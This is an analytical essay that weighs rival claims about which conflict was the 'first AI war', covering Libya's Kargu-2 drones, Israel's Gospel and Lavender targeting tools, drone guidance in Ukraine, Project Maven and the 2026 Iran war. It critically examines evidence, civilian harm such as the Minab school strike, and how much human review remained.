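Weapons that attack without an operator are much older than these wars. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, dives at sources of radar signals, and a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. The newer capability is recognising a target by its appearance or by patterns in records about it.

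### Libya, 2020

In March 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later the UN's panel of experts on Libya reported that armed drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had hunted down his retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. Its maker, STM, advertises that it can recognise vehicles and people. The panel added that the weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

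Journalists noticed the passage two months later. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone weapons, wrote that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing someone (KPBS, 2021).

The panel had established much less than that. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the Red Cross, reprints the relevant paragraphs beside an article from The Verge. The panel described how the drones were set up, but did not say whether any had attacked while out of contact with its operator, or whether any had killed anybody. The Verge's writer took the panel to mean that Haftar's troops had "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but the panel used those words about his Pantsir anti-aircraft systems. Howitzers and rocket launchers were also firing at the same troops, so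 it would be hard to tell which weapon killed whom.

Turkey denied the story. According to EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive spoke of an operator pressing a button, and the Turkish official Ismail Demir said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey's procedure for giving the final order was perfectly clear. Both had reason to deny it, because the drones had reached Libya in breach of a UN arms embargo. STM also had reason to exaggerate in its brochures, so neither the denials nor the brochures are good evidence.

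*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that it is "impossible to say" whether the attack crossed the threshold. The drones could probably pick out moving objects, and perhaps tell people from cars, but people had programmed the mission. The attack would have looked the same from the ground whether or not a pilot was in control. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the argument over the first robot killing was a distraction. In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021), he asked instead whether the drone could recognise a fighter who was wounded or trying to surrender, which matters a great deal when the targets are already running away.

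Libya therefore has at most a possible claim to first use. When the panel called Turkey's technology "a decisive element" in Haftar's defeat, it meant the whole package of armed drones, jammers, intelligence and surveillance. This fits what Calcara and colleagues found about the same war.

### Israel's announcement in May 2021

Israel's army itself called its eleven days of fighting in Gaza the first AI war. CUFI's *Israel’s operation against Hamas was the world’s first AI war* (2021), a reprint of a Jerusalem Post story, quotes a senior intelligence officer as saying that AI had for the first time been "a key component and power multiplier". The army had put all its information on Gaza's armed groups onto one platform, and Unit 8200, its signals intelligence branch, had written several programs to search it, including the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other objects to investigate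 as targets.

The officer also called it a first "for the IDF", the Israeli army, which is a modest claim and probably true. But All Israel News' *Israel's war with Gaza considered the first artificial intelligence military conflict* reported that AI-guided drones had looked for rocket launchers, and that this was believed to be the first use of AI in any conflict this century. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Will emerging technology dominate conventional battlefield?* repeated this broader claim, which was wrong because American forces had taken object-recognition software to three wars in December 2017.

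The announcement included no figures for judging what the software had added. The Guardian, in a passage reproduced by OODA Loop, called the army's claims about new technology "bold but unverifiable". Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad still fired more than 4,300 rockets and mortar shells during the eleven days. On 7 October 2023 Hamas surprised the same intelligence services and led an attack that killed about 1,200 people. A program for listing buildings to bomb would not have prevented this, but the attack is still a reason to doubt that AI had given Israel a decisive advantage over Hamas. The best argument for calling the 2021 war the first AI war is that it brought lasting change to Israel's own army, which used the Gospel again two years later on a much larger scale.

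### How much is automated in Ukraine

Hudson Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Future Warfare* calls the war in Ukraine the first in which both sides use AI. Specifying "both sides" makes this claim safer than most of its kind. Its evidence is mixed. It cites Russian cyber attacks, a fake video of President Zelensky surrendering, and Ukrainian software for recognising faces and analysing intelligence. Zelensky answered the crude video within hours, and Russia's cyber attacks, with or without AI, did little to help its army.

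A later version of the label refers to algorithms. Engelsberg Ideas' *The first algorithmic war* (2026) introduces a book by four authors, including a former commander of Britain's field army, and claims that Ukraine's innovations have changed warfare more than anything since 1945. But the notice mostly describes engineers, soldiers, start-ups and politicians adapting quickly together. That may be a better explanation of Ukraine's success, and it does not depend on how much of the work software does.

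Software does much of the searching for targets. Programs mark possible Russian vehicles in drone video and add them to Delta, Ukraine's shared digital map. The defence ministry says they find thousands a week. Alex Karp, head of the American data company Palantir, said in early 2023 that his firm was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. He had a commercial interest in making that claim, and an officer still decides what to strike.

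Far fewer drones steer themselves on the final approach to the target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that guidance software could raise the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates a unit would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The average gain is probably smaller, since Watling and Reynolds found that 20 to 40 per cent of ordinary FPVs were already reaching their targets. The software also loses targets that are camouflaged or blend into the background, particularly with a cheap camera.

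By Bondar's count, Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the more than 2 million FPVs it made that year. In 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 more guidance kits. Even if all of them arrived, they would have equipped fewer than one in fifty of the FPVs made in a year at the 2024 rate, though other firms also make such kits. Jamming cannot stop fibre-optic drones, so their spread has since removed part of the reason for buying guidance kits.

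Drones that choose their own targets are rarer still. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian model, the V2U, could do so, but nobody outside Russia knows how often it has. Ukraine's security service said that in its raid on Russian air bases that month, AI took over when some of the 117 drones lost their signal. Those drones were following planned routes to parked bombers, which is much easier than finding a hidden soldier. In 2025 and 2026, software did most of the video sorting and steered a small minority of drones in their last seconds of flight, but people still chose nearly all the targets.

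### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The strongest evidence of wide use of AI comes from Gaza after October 2023. Israel struck more than 22,000 targets in the first ten weeks of bombing, or over 300 a day, and the army said AI had helped select many of them, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). In the 51-day war of 2014, it struck about 110 a day, by the army's figures.

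Two programs, the Gospel and Lavender, became famous. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) compares data from many sources and suggests buildings or other objects for an analyst to examine. Lavender deals with people. Human Rights Watch (2024) pieced together how it probably works from press reports, a book by the head of Unit 8200, and a talk that the unit's chief of data science gave in February 2023. In the talk, he described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

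The method is called positive-unlabelled learning. It starts with a group of people whom the army already regards as militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, a mixture of civilians and unidentified militants. The algorithm looks for traits common in the first group, then scores everyone else by how many they share. Officers set the score above which someone counts as a possible target.

An algorithm trained this way gets no examples of confirmed civilians, so little in its training would stop it from treating an innocent habit as suspicious if the habit is common among militants. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in The Jerusalem Post, traits that raised a person's score included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing address or telephone. Most people in Gaza had to move at least once during the war, and many changed phones, so these changes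 would have become much less informative while the army was relying on them.

The best-known numbers come from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, based on interviews with anonymous intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and the list of suspects reached 37,000 at one point. Its training data had included some civil defence workers. The officers said they knew Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten. One called the human check a "rubber stamp" that took about 20 seconds, mostly to make sure the target was a man (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

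The 90 per cent figure probably means that nine in ten people on the list had some link to an armed group, so a list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 people with no such link. If the program had instead misjudged one civilian in ten, it would have listed over 100,000 of Gaza's million or so adults. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 200 hours. At an hour a name, the review would have taken one officer some eighteen years, or a hundred officers a little over two months. The software may have saved the army time, but people decided to spend 20 seconds on each name, and the army could have spent much longer.

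### The army's denials

The army rejects this account. In an April 2024 statement archived by the AI Incident Database, it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the army calls the reports that the programs select targets by themselves "completely false" (IDF, 2024). Under its rules, a trained analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander must assess the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

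The April statement is hard to reconcile with Unit 8200's own talk about finding new terrorists. It also shows how the army's use of the term "AI" changed. The army advertised AI as a reason for its success in 2021 and as late as December 2023, but once reporters connected the software to civilian deaths, it preferred "database" and "big data processing".

The account of the rules is more credible, but it does not refute what the officers said about the first weeks of the war. Practice can differ from the rules, particularly when commanders are demanding more targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the army does not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. Three people independently told the Washington Post about the scoring, so that part is probably right. The 20 seconds and the one-in-ten error rate still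 depend on Abraham's anonymous sources. Only the army has the strike records that would settle the matter, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools.

The third program, Where's Daddy?, is less in doubt. It alerts officers when the phone of a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool that does this. It warned that a phone's position is too imprecise for aiming a strike and that someone else may have the phone.

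The Israeli army also used language models. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen steeply after October 2023, largely to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, and that staff had found translation errors.

It is hard to say how differently the war would have gone without the software. Israel controlled the air, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* describes an enemy with no real air defences and an Israeli intelligence network among the densest in any modern conflict. Israel could have bombed Gaza heavily using lists drawn up by hand, though it would probably have run short of names and buildings sooner. Abraham's sources said commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, which the army disputes. Such a rule would kill many civilians whether people or software made the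 list. The tools sped up the bombing but did not bring a decisive victory, and Hamas still controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire began in October 2025.

### Israel and Iran, June 2025

Gity, a lieutenant colonel, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in the Iran War Established a New Standard* (2025) that the twelve-day war was the first large conflict in which AI was "indispensable", a stronger claim than anyone had made about Gaza. His reason was that the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had followed a digital war plan built with AI. Officials told the Associated Press that month that AI had helped Israel sort through intelligence on Iran's generals and nuclear scientists, several of whom Israel killed on the first night.

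Calling AI "indispensable" implies that it had a decisive effect, and the nuclear strikes are a poor example of that. The world had known about the plant at Natanz since 2002 and the one at Fordow since 2009, so nobody needed software to find them. Destroying them took aircraft that could reach them, very heavy American bombs, and Iranian air defences weakened by Israeli strikes in October 2024. AI could have made more difference to the hunt for individuals and mobile missile launchers, where hours matter. Israel published film of its aircraft hitting launchers, but the film does not show how Israel found them. Israel also had agents inside Iran. Because the planning had taken months, analysts without AI might have produced much the same list of generals from the same intelligence.

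### Maven in Somalia

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, before any of these wars, because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The programme attracted no label at the time. Google helped to build the software until 2018, when it withdrew after protests by its staff and Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts drone, radar and satellite data and written reports on one screen. This can shorten the time it takes to find a target, check it against other information and pass it to a weapon. The United States used Maven in nearly all its strikes on Iran in 2026, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

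The journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* revealed that American forces had taken the Maven software to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. That date allowed Airwars, a group that counts civilian deaths from air strikes, to compare the two years before the software reached Somalia with the two years after. The comparison, in Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), uses the group's records of alleged American strikes. The figures are in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

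| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the extra strikes and 19 from the higher toll per strike. The change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be chance, because the numbers are small: roughly 9 of 64 strikes against a little over 30 of 153.

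The comparison also cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a rule requiring officers to be nearly certain they would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The Pentagon does not publish which strikes involved Maven, and Shabibi says this makes it nearly impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's part in the harm.

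He found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm or made strikes more accurate. That is right, but it doesn't show that AI failed to do so. Relaxed rules could have hidden a real improvement, just as they could account for the whole increase. A proper test would compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, and only the Pentagon could run it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but checking that claim would require the same strike records.

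Manson reports that the software's first models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone video.

In the version published in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi 2026) begins with the American raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State's leader in October 2019. Maven detected a vehicle near the compound that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but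 the detection did not show whether the men inside were fighters. It also gave a commander in the middle of a raid one more thing to judge in very little time.

### Several wars with one title

Each war can hold the title only under its own definition of AI. The table gives the most that the evidence supports.

| War | First use | Wide use | Decisive effect | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
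| Iraq, Syria and Somalia, from 2017 | Good claim, for recognising objects in drone video | Unknown, because the records are secret | No sign of it | Yes, in American forces |
| Libya, 2020 | Possible, for a drone choosing a human target | No evidence | Only for Turkey's help as a whole | Weak |
| Gaza, May 2021 | Only for Israel's army | Plausible, without figures | No | Yes, in Israel's army |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Plausible, for both sides using AI | Yes for sorting video, little for steering drones | Not shown for AI | Likely, but too early to judge |
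| Gaza, from October 2023 | No | Yes, the strongest case | On the pace of bombing, probably; on the outcome, no | Too early to judge |
| Israel and Iran, June 2025 | No | Plausible | Claimed, not shown | Too early to judge |

Even 2017 is too late a starting date if planning software counts as AI. American officers used DART, a program that grew out of AI research, to schedule the movement of troops and cargo in the 1991 Gulf War. Few people would call the Gulf War the first AI war, because they don't think of scheduling transport as AI warfare, but DART was AI by the standards of its day.

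The definition also has legal consequences. In November 2026 governments met at a UN conference to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny, the UN's definition requires the same system to select and strike a target. That would include a Kargu-2 if it did both on its own, but exclude Maven. It would also exclude the Gospel and Lavender, because they pass their suggestions to an officer, however brief the officer's review.

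## The 2026 Iran war and the claim that AI has transformed conflict

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used the Maven Smart System in nearly all their strikes. No earlier conflict better fits the label "first AI war". American officials have published a few figures about the bombing, and the war has lasted long enough to compare those figures with its results.

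### Nine months of war

On the first day the attackers killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and several other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states that host them. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which tankers use to leave the Persian Gulf, causing a worldwide fuel crisis. The heaviest bombing, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days, until Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April. Talks failed within the week, and the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. Fighting resumed on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships, and the blockade soon resumed too.

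In late November, talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in March, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Khamenei's son now leads Iran. The headline of CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* suggests that the war was still unsettled in early December.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, says they met their objectives in under forty days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. The bombing destroyed a great deal, but American leaders also spoke at various times of overthrowing the government and reopening the strait, and by late November they had achieved neither. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that Iran was still striking American forces and tankers at the time, and that President Trump and his vice president have acknowledged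 that the war probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November elections. The Pentagon put the cost so far at $48.3 billion.

### What Maven did

Officers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to checking the result. The US Air Force divides it into six steps: find, fix (establish the exact position), track, target (choose a weapon and get approval), engage and assess.

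Maven was used mainly before a weapon was fired, to mark possible targets and gather the intelligence about them on one screen. According to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), planners then used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to sort the information and help decide on targets and priorities. Its author, the political scientist Jon Lindsay, calls this a decision-support system, meaning software that gives people information for a decision, rather than a weapon that selects or attacks targets itself.

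Cooper has said that AI turned processes that used to take hours or days into seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, repeats his claim as evidence of a potential advantage. The claim probably holds for some steps, such as searching images or matching a phone signal to a building, but speeding up one step shortens the whole chain only by the time saved on that step. If sorting the intelligence takes three hours, review and approval take two, and the aircraft needs two more to arrive, cutting the sorting to three seconds shortens the chain from seven hours to about four. The gain matters most for moving targets, such as missile launchers, and hardly at all for fixed ones, such as a headquarters.

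Brennan also gives an example unrelated to choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force special operations, said that AI had cut the time needed to get a threat warning to a cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. Nobody has published an estimate of how many aircraft the faster warnings saved, but this may turn out to be one of the more valuable things the software did, because pilots can use a warning that arrives before the missile does.

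### Comparing the pace with 2003

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. O'Connor dates the 13,000 figure to the one-month mark, which would make the average about 430. The pace slowed as the campaign went on. The military counted about 6,000 targets in the first two weeks, or nearly 430 a day. If the total took 38 days, the average for the remaining days was about 290.

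For comparison, the main bombing in the American-led invasion of Iraq, a large campaign fought before such software existed, began on the night of 21 March 2003. The coalition flew about 1,700 sorties that night, a count that includes some 500 cruise missiles, and officials spoke of several hundred targets. The first day in Iran was therefore larger, perhaps two or three times as large.

Over a month, the comparison depends on what is being counted. By the US Air Force's tally, coalition aircraft attacked about 19,900 aim points in Iraq between 19 March and 18 April 2003. An aim point is a single spot where a bomb is meant to land, and one target, such as an airfield, can have a dozen of them. Nearly four-fifths were Iraqi ground forces, which pilots often found for themselves. The other 4,300 were mostly air defences, command posts and suspected missile sites, which are much more like the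 targets in Iran.

| | Iraq, 2003 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First day of the main bombing | Several hundred targets | More than 1,000 targets |
| First month or so | About 19,900 aim points, 4,300 of them away from the ground battle | 13,000 targets |
| Ground invasion | Yes | No |
| The enemy government after nine months | Overthrown | In power |

The Americans hit at least three times as many planned targets in Iran as in Iraq in 2003. Software is only one possible reason. In 2003 the planners spared much of Iraq's infrastructure because they expected to run the country afterwards, and most of their aircraft were busy supporting the army. The number of targets struck on the first day of a war was also rising long before anyone used machine learning to find targets. In 1991 the coalition struck about 150 separate targets in its first 24 hours. By 2003 the first-day total had risen severalfold,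 mostly because guided bombs allowed one aircraft to hit several targets.

The first day is also weak evidence of what software can do quickly, because planners draw up most of a first day's targets in advance. The United States had been collecting information on Iranian bases for decades. But Bloomberg News reported in September that Trump had pressed for an overwhelming attack in the last days of February, which left less time to compile the target list. If so, Maven may have helped planners complete it.

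The best evidence of Maven's effect is on the number of staff that targeting needs. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had spent several years practising with the software. She reported in 2024 that about 20 people using it could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in 2003. Her evidence came from exercises, and the comparison is rough. But even a tenfold reduction in staff would be large, and it would let a headquarters produce a long list of targets with few people.

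By July the United States had few targets left in Iran. Cooper told Washington that they "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor, who compares this with complaints from American commanders in Korea and from Donald Rumsfeld about Afghanistan. This suggests that the United States did not fail to win for lack of targets, which Maven was supposed to supply. Iran still had weapons to attack ships and bases. Either the software could not find them, or they were too well protected, or Iran had so many small boats, drones and mines that destroying most of them did not reopen the strait.

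### Three minutes per target

John Arquilla, who helped coin the word "cyberwar" in 1993, used the strike figures to estimate how much thought went into each attack. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), he takes an average of about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, which leaves just under three minutes for each. He adds that the Air Force hopes eventually to hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave under four seconds for each.

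This division assumes that a single team reviews the targets one after another. A military headquarters has many people working at once, so the formula should include them:

minutes per target = review teams × 1,440 ÷ targets per day

Each target would get nearly an hour with 20 teams working around the clock, and almost five hours with 100 teams. The calculation also leaves out the time reviewers spent examining many of the fixed targets before the war began. Three minutes is therefore not an estimate of how long anyone spent on a target.

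Arquilla's concern is still reasonable because some steps are hard to divide among many people. Only a few senior officers can approve the riskiest strikes, and there are a limited number of military lawyers and analysts who know a particular Iranian province. A commander who had to approve 500 strikes a day in person would have less than three minutes for each, even working around the clock. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets or how long they took, so both the three-minute figure and the assurance that reviewers had enough time are guesses.

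At a higher goal such as 1,000 targets an hour, giving each target even ten minutes would require about 170 teams working at the same time, 24 hours a day. Saving staff is one of the software's main attractions, and an army that uses it to cut its targeting staff a hundredfold will not have those teams.

### The school at Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh was a primary school for boys and girls in Minab, in southern Iran. On the first morning of the war, the staff heard that Tehran was under attack and began calling parents to collect their children. Shortly before half past eleven, missiles hit a neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force, and at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile struck the school while many of the children were still inside.

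Accounts differ on how many people died.

| Account | Deaths |
|---|---|
| The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), 11 March | At least 175, most of them children |
| Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 24 March | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| Iranian state media, in a CNN report carried by KEYT, July | 168 children and 14 adults |
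| Arquilla, August | 150, including 120 children |
| O'Connor, November | 156, including 120 children |

The explosion left many bodies in pieces, which helps to explain why the counts differ. In July Iranian officials said that DNA tests had matched 62 fragments to 32 of the pupils. The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, so somebody probably confused the two. The later counts, which are lower and agree on 120 children, are likely to be closest to the true number.

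Trump blamed Iran on 7 March. Four days later The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, had worked out the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once been part of the Guard's base. Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, in which a wall appears between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016 and a football pitch is visible by 2017. The data was therefore about a decade out of date.

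Later reports made simple ignorance a less likely explanation for the failure. Three people told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's program for developing targets. CNN's report, carried by KEYT, traced the failures back over several years and stages of review. Bloomberg's sources blamed gaps in the information about the site, cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians, and too much reliance on AI.

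Nobody has published evidence that Maven or Claude chose the school. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported that month. Both companies have reasons to avoid blame, but their statements are consistent with what is known so far. If CNN's sources are right, software correctly warned that the data was old, and people overrode the warning.

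Americans have made this kind of mistake without AI. After the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, its government said its databases had the embassy at its former location. China has never accepted that explanation. O'Connor mentions an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators attributed the mistake to an overwhelmed crew.

AI could still have contributed to the deaths at Minab by making the target list longer than the staff could check. This is the most plausible way there might have been "too much reliance on AI", and the hardest to prove from outside. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often come from false assumptions nobody questions, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up the error. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more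 than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

CNN reported that by early July the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the third and last stage of its damage assessment, which the agency almost always carries out. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, argued that early news of the school's destruction gave American forces time to reconsider later strikes on the same area.

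Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because American forces had aimed at the building knowing there was a substantial risk that it was civilian. The American government has not formally accepted responsibility. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had released no findings more than 120 days after the strike, although the military had evidence almost at once that the school's site had been hit. O'Connor found that the inquiry was still unpublished on 26 November. Without it, people on each side can still give contradictory accounts of how the target was reviewed. Arquilla writes that no one took the time to check recent satellite images,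 while Matthew Fecteau, an American army officer, writes that people validated the strike with satellite images and intelligence reviews.

### Was it the first AI war?

Three writers who used the label in 2026 meant rather different things by it. The political commentator Nina Schick told the New Statesman in March that "this is the first AI war". In *Nina Schick*, O'Reilly (2026) introduces Schick's idea of "industrial intelligence", by which she means that states now use AI to exercise hard power as well as to make money. She sees the war as part of a contest between the United States and China over computing, electricity and industry. Her account may well describe that contest accurately, but it explains little about how the war was fought, and it could be true even if Maven had made no difference to any strike.

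In *The First AI War* (*Naval War College Review*, 2026), Linn describes AI as the latest wave in a long history of military invention and points to recent developments inside the Defense Department. Linn's claim is mainly about lasting change in one armed force.

Andi Widjajanto (2026) makes a much bolder claim in *AI war has arrived, but the revolution isn’t done*, an essay written for the Jakarta Post after 29 days of war. He grants that armed forces have used AI for decades, but says they used it for separate jobs that people still linked together, so no campaign could go faster than its human planners. In Iran, he writes, connected AI systems ran every step of the kill chain at once. One program matched weapons to targets in 90 seconds. LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone, chose its point of impact without human approval in the last phase of flight. When software rated the damage from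 a strike as insufficient, it put the site back in the queue for the next wave. Commanders remained only at the edges of the process, where they gave authorisation.

He therefore calls the war an incomplete revolution in military affairs. If every step had really run this way, he would be right that something important had changed, because the speed of a campaign would no longer depend on its staff. The Al Habtoor Research Centre goes further in its account of the operations in Caracas and Tehran in early 2026, describing AI as having moved from an advisory tool to a "field commander".

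The published evidence does not support either description. Officials, Brennan and Lindsay all describe software that recommends and people who decide. The missing damage assessment at Minab seems inconsistent with a closed loop that checked its own results. Drones that steer themselves in their last seconds of flight had already been used in Ukraine. Widjajanto also wrongly cites GPS-guided bombs as the precedent from 1991, since the guided bombs used in that war were laser-guided.

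Fecteau's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) makes the opposite case. Analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders make the final decision, so he thinks the label hides how much of the work people still do. He cites the Army's targeting manual, which makes commanders the final authority. But the manual sets out what is supposed to happen, as the Israeli army's rules did in Gaza, and practice may differ when a president wants a very large attack quickly. Fecteau partly concedes this. He worries that a machine's recommendation seems certain, and that reviewers will increasingly confirm the software's reasoning instead of challenging it. This is a more serious concern than fully automatic killing, because it could happen while everyone obeys the manual.

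The label is wrong if it means that AI had never been used in war before. American forces had been using Maven since 2017, as Shabibi recounts, and Israel had used the Gospel and Lavender in Gaza. American forces had also already used Maven and Claude together in Venezuela. The label is much more accurate as a description of scale, because no military was publicly known to have used such software for so many strikes in so short a time.

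Arquilla and Steven Feldstein have the stronger argument on whether AI had a decisive effect. Arquilla considers the war one more failure of strategic air power, the attempt to defeat a country mainly by bombing it, and blames the Air Force's obsession with tempo. He notes that bombs hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals in the following weeks. Feldstein, a former American diplomat at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. In his account, the software largely did what its makers designed it to do, which was to produce as many valuable targets as possible, but it could not determine whether striking them would make Iran give in. O'Connor's article is closer to Feldstein's view that people asked the wrong thing of AI than to its own headline, which says AI "betrayed" the war.

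Arquilla has argued since the 1990s that information should let small, scattered forces do the work of large ones, so he would expect a bombing campaign to disappoint with or without AI. The facts of this war still support him, because Iran's greatest advantage was its position beside the strait, and 13,000 strikes did not remove that advantage.

A technology can help one side in a war that still ends badly for that side. Without Maven, the United States would still have had its aircraft, its guided weapons and much of its target list, but it would probably have hit fewer targets, needed more staff and perhaps lost more aircraft. Faster targeting might have mattered most against mobile launchers, which Fecteau notes often escaped in 1991. The fairest test of Maven's military value would be to compare how many launchers were found and destroyed with and without it. The Pentagon has instead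 advertised the total number of targets, which cannot show how much the software helped.

### Cheaper prediction and human judgement

Lindsay had set out a general theory of military AI before the war, in a 2022 article in the journal International Security with the economist Avi Goldfarb. They treated machine learning as a way to make prediction cheaper. Prediction here means filling in missing information, which includes recognising a lorry in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. A decision also requires data to predict from and judgement about what the possible outcomes are worth. When something becomes cheaper, people usually want more of the things they use with it, as cheaper cars raise the demand for petrol. Goldfarb and Lindsay concluded that cheaper prediction makes good data and sound judgement more valuable, and so makes people more important in war.

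A simple calculation shows how the two parts of a decision differ. Suppose software estimates a probability p that a building is a barracks and not a school. Let V be the military value of destroying a barracks and H the harm of destroying a school, measured on the same scale. Attacking is worthwhile only if

p × V > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H ÷ (V + H)

If a commander thinks the harm is nine times as great as the value, the software must be more than 90 per cent sure. If he thinks it is 99 times as great, it must be more than 99 per cent sure. Better software improves the estimate of p. It does not settle how much a school full of children matters compared with a barracks, which is for people to decide, whether or not they write a number down. (The law of war asks more than this of a commander, who must also take precautions to find out what the building is.)

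By the same arithmetic, speed makes judgement more important. If each of 13,000 targets had a 99 per cent chance of being correct, about 130 would be wrong. With the same accuracy, strikes on 4,000 targets would include about 40 mistakes. These figures are illustrations, since nobody outside the Pentagon knows the real error rate, but an army that triples its strikes has to cut its error rate by two-thirds to avoid doing more accidental harm than before.

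Goldfarb and Lindsay also sorted decisions by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgement. Automation works well when the data is good and the aim is clear, as in shooting down an incoming missile. They called automation premature when the aim is clear but the data is poor. The strike on Minab fits this second case closely, because the aim of striking a Revolutionary Guard base was clear but the record of which buildings belonged to it was ten years old. The decision to go to war was the hardest kind, with poor information about how Iran would respond and no agreement about what counted as success.

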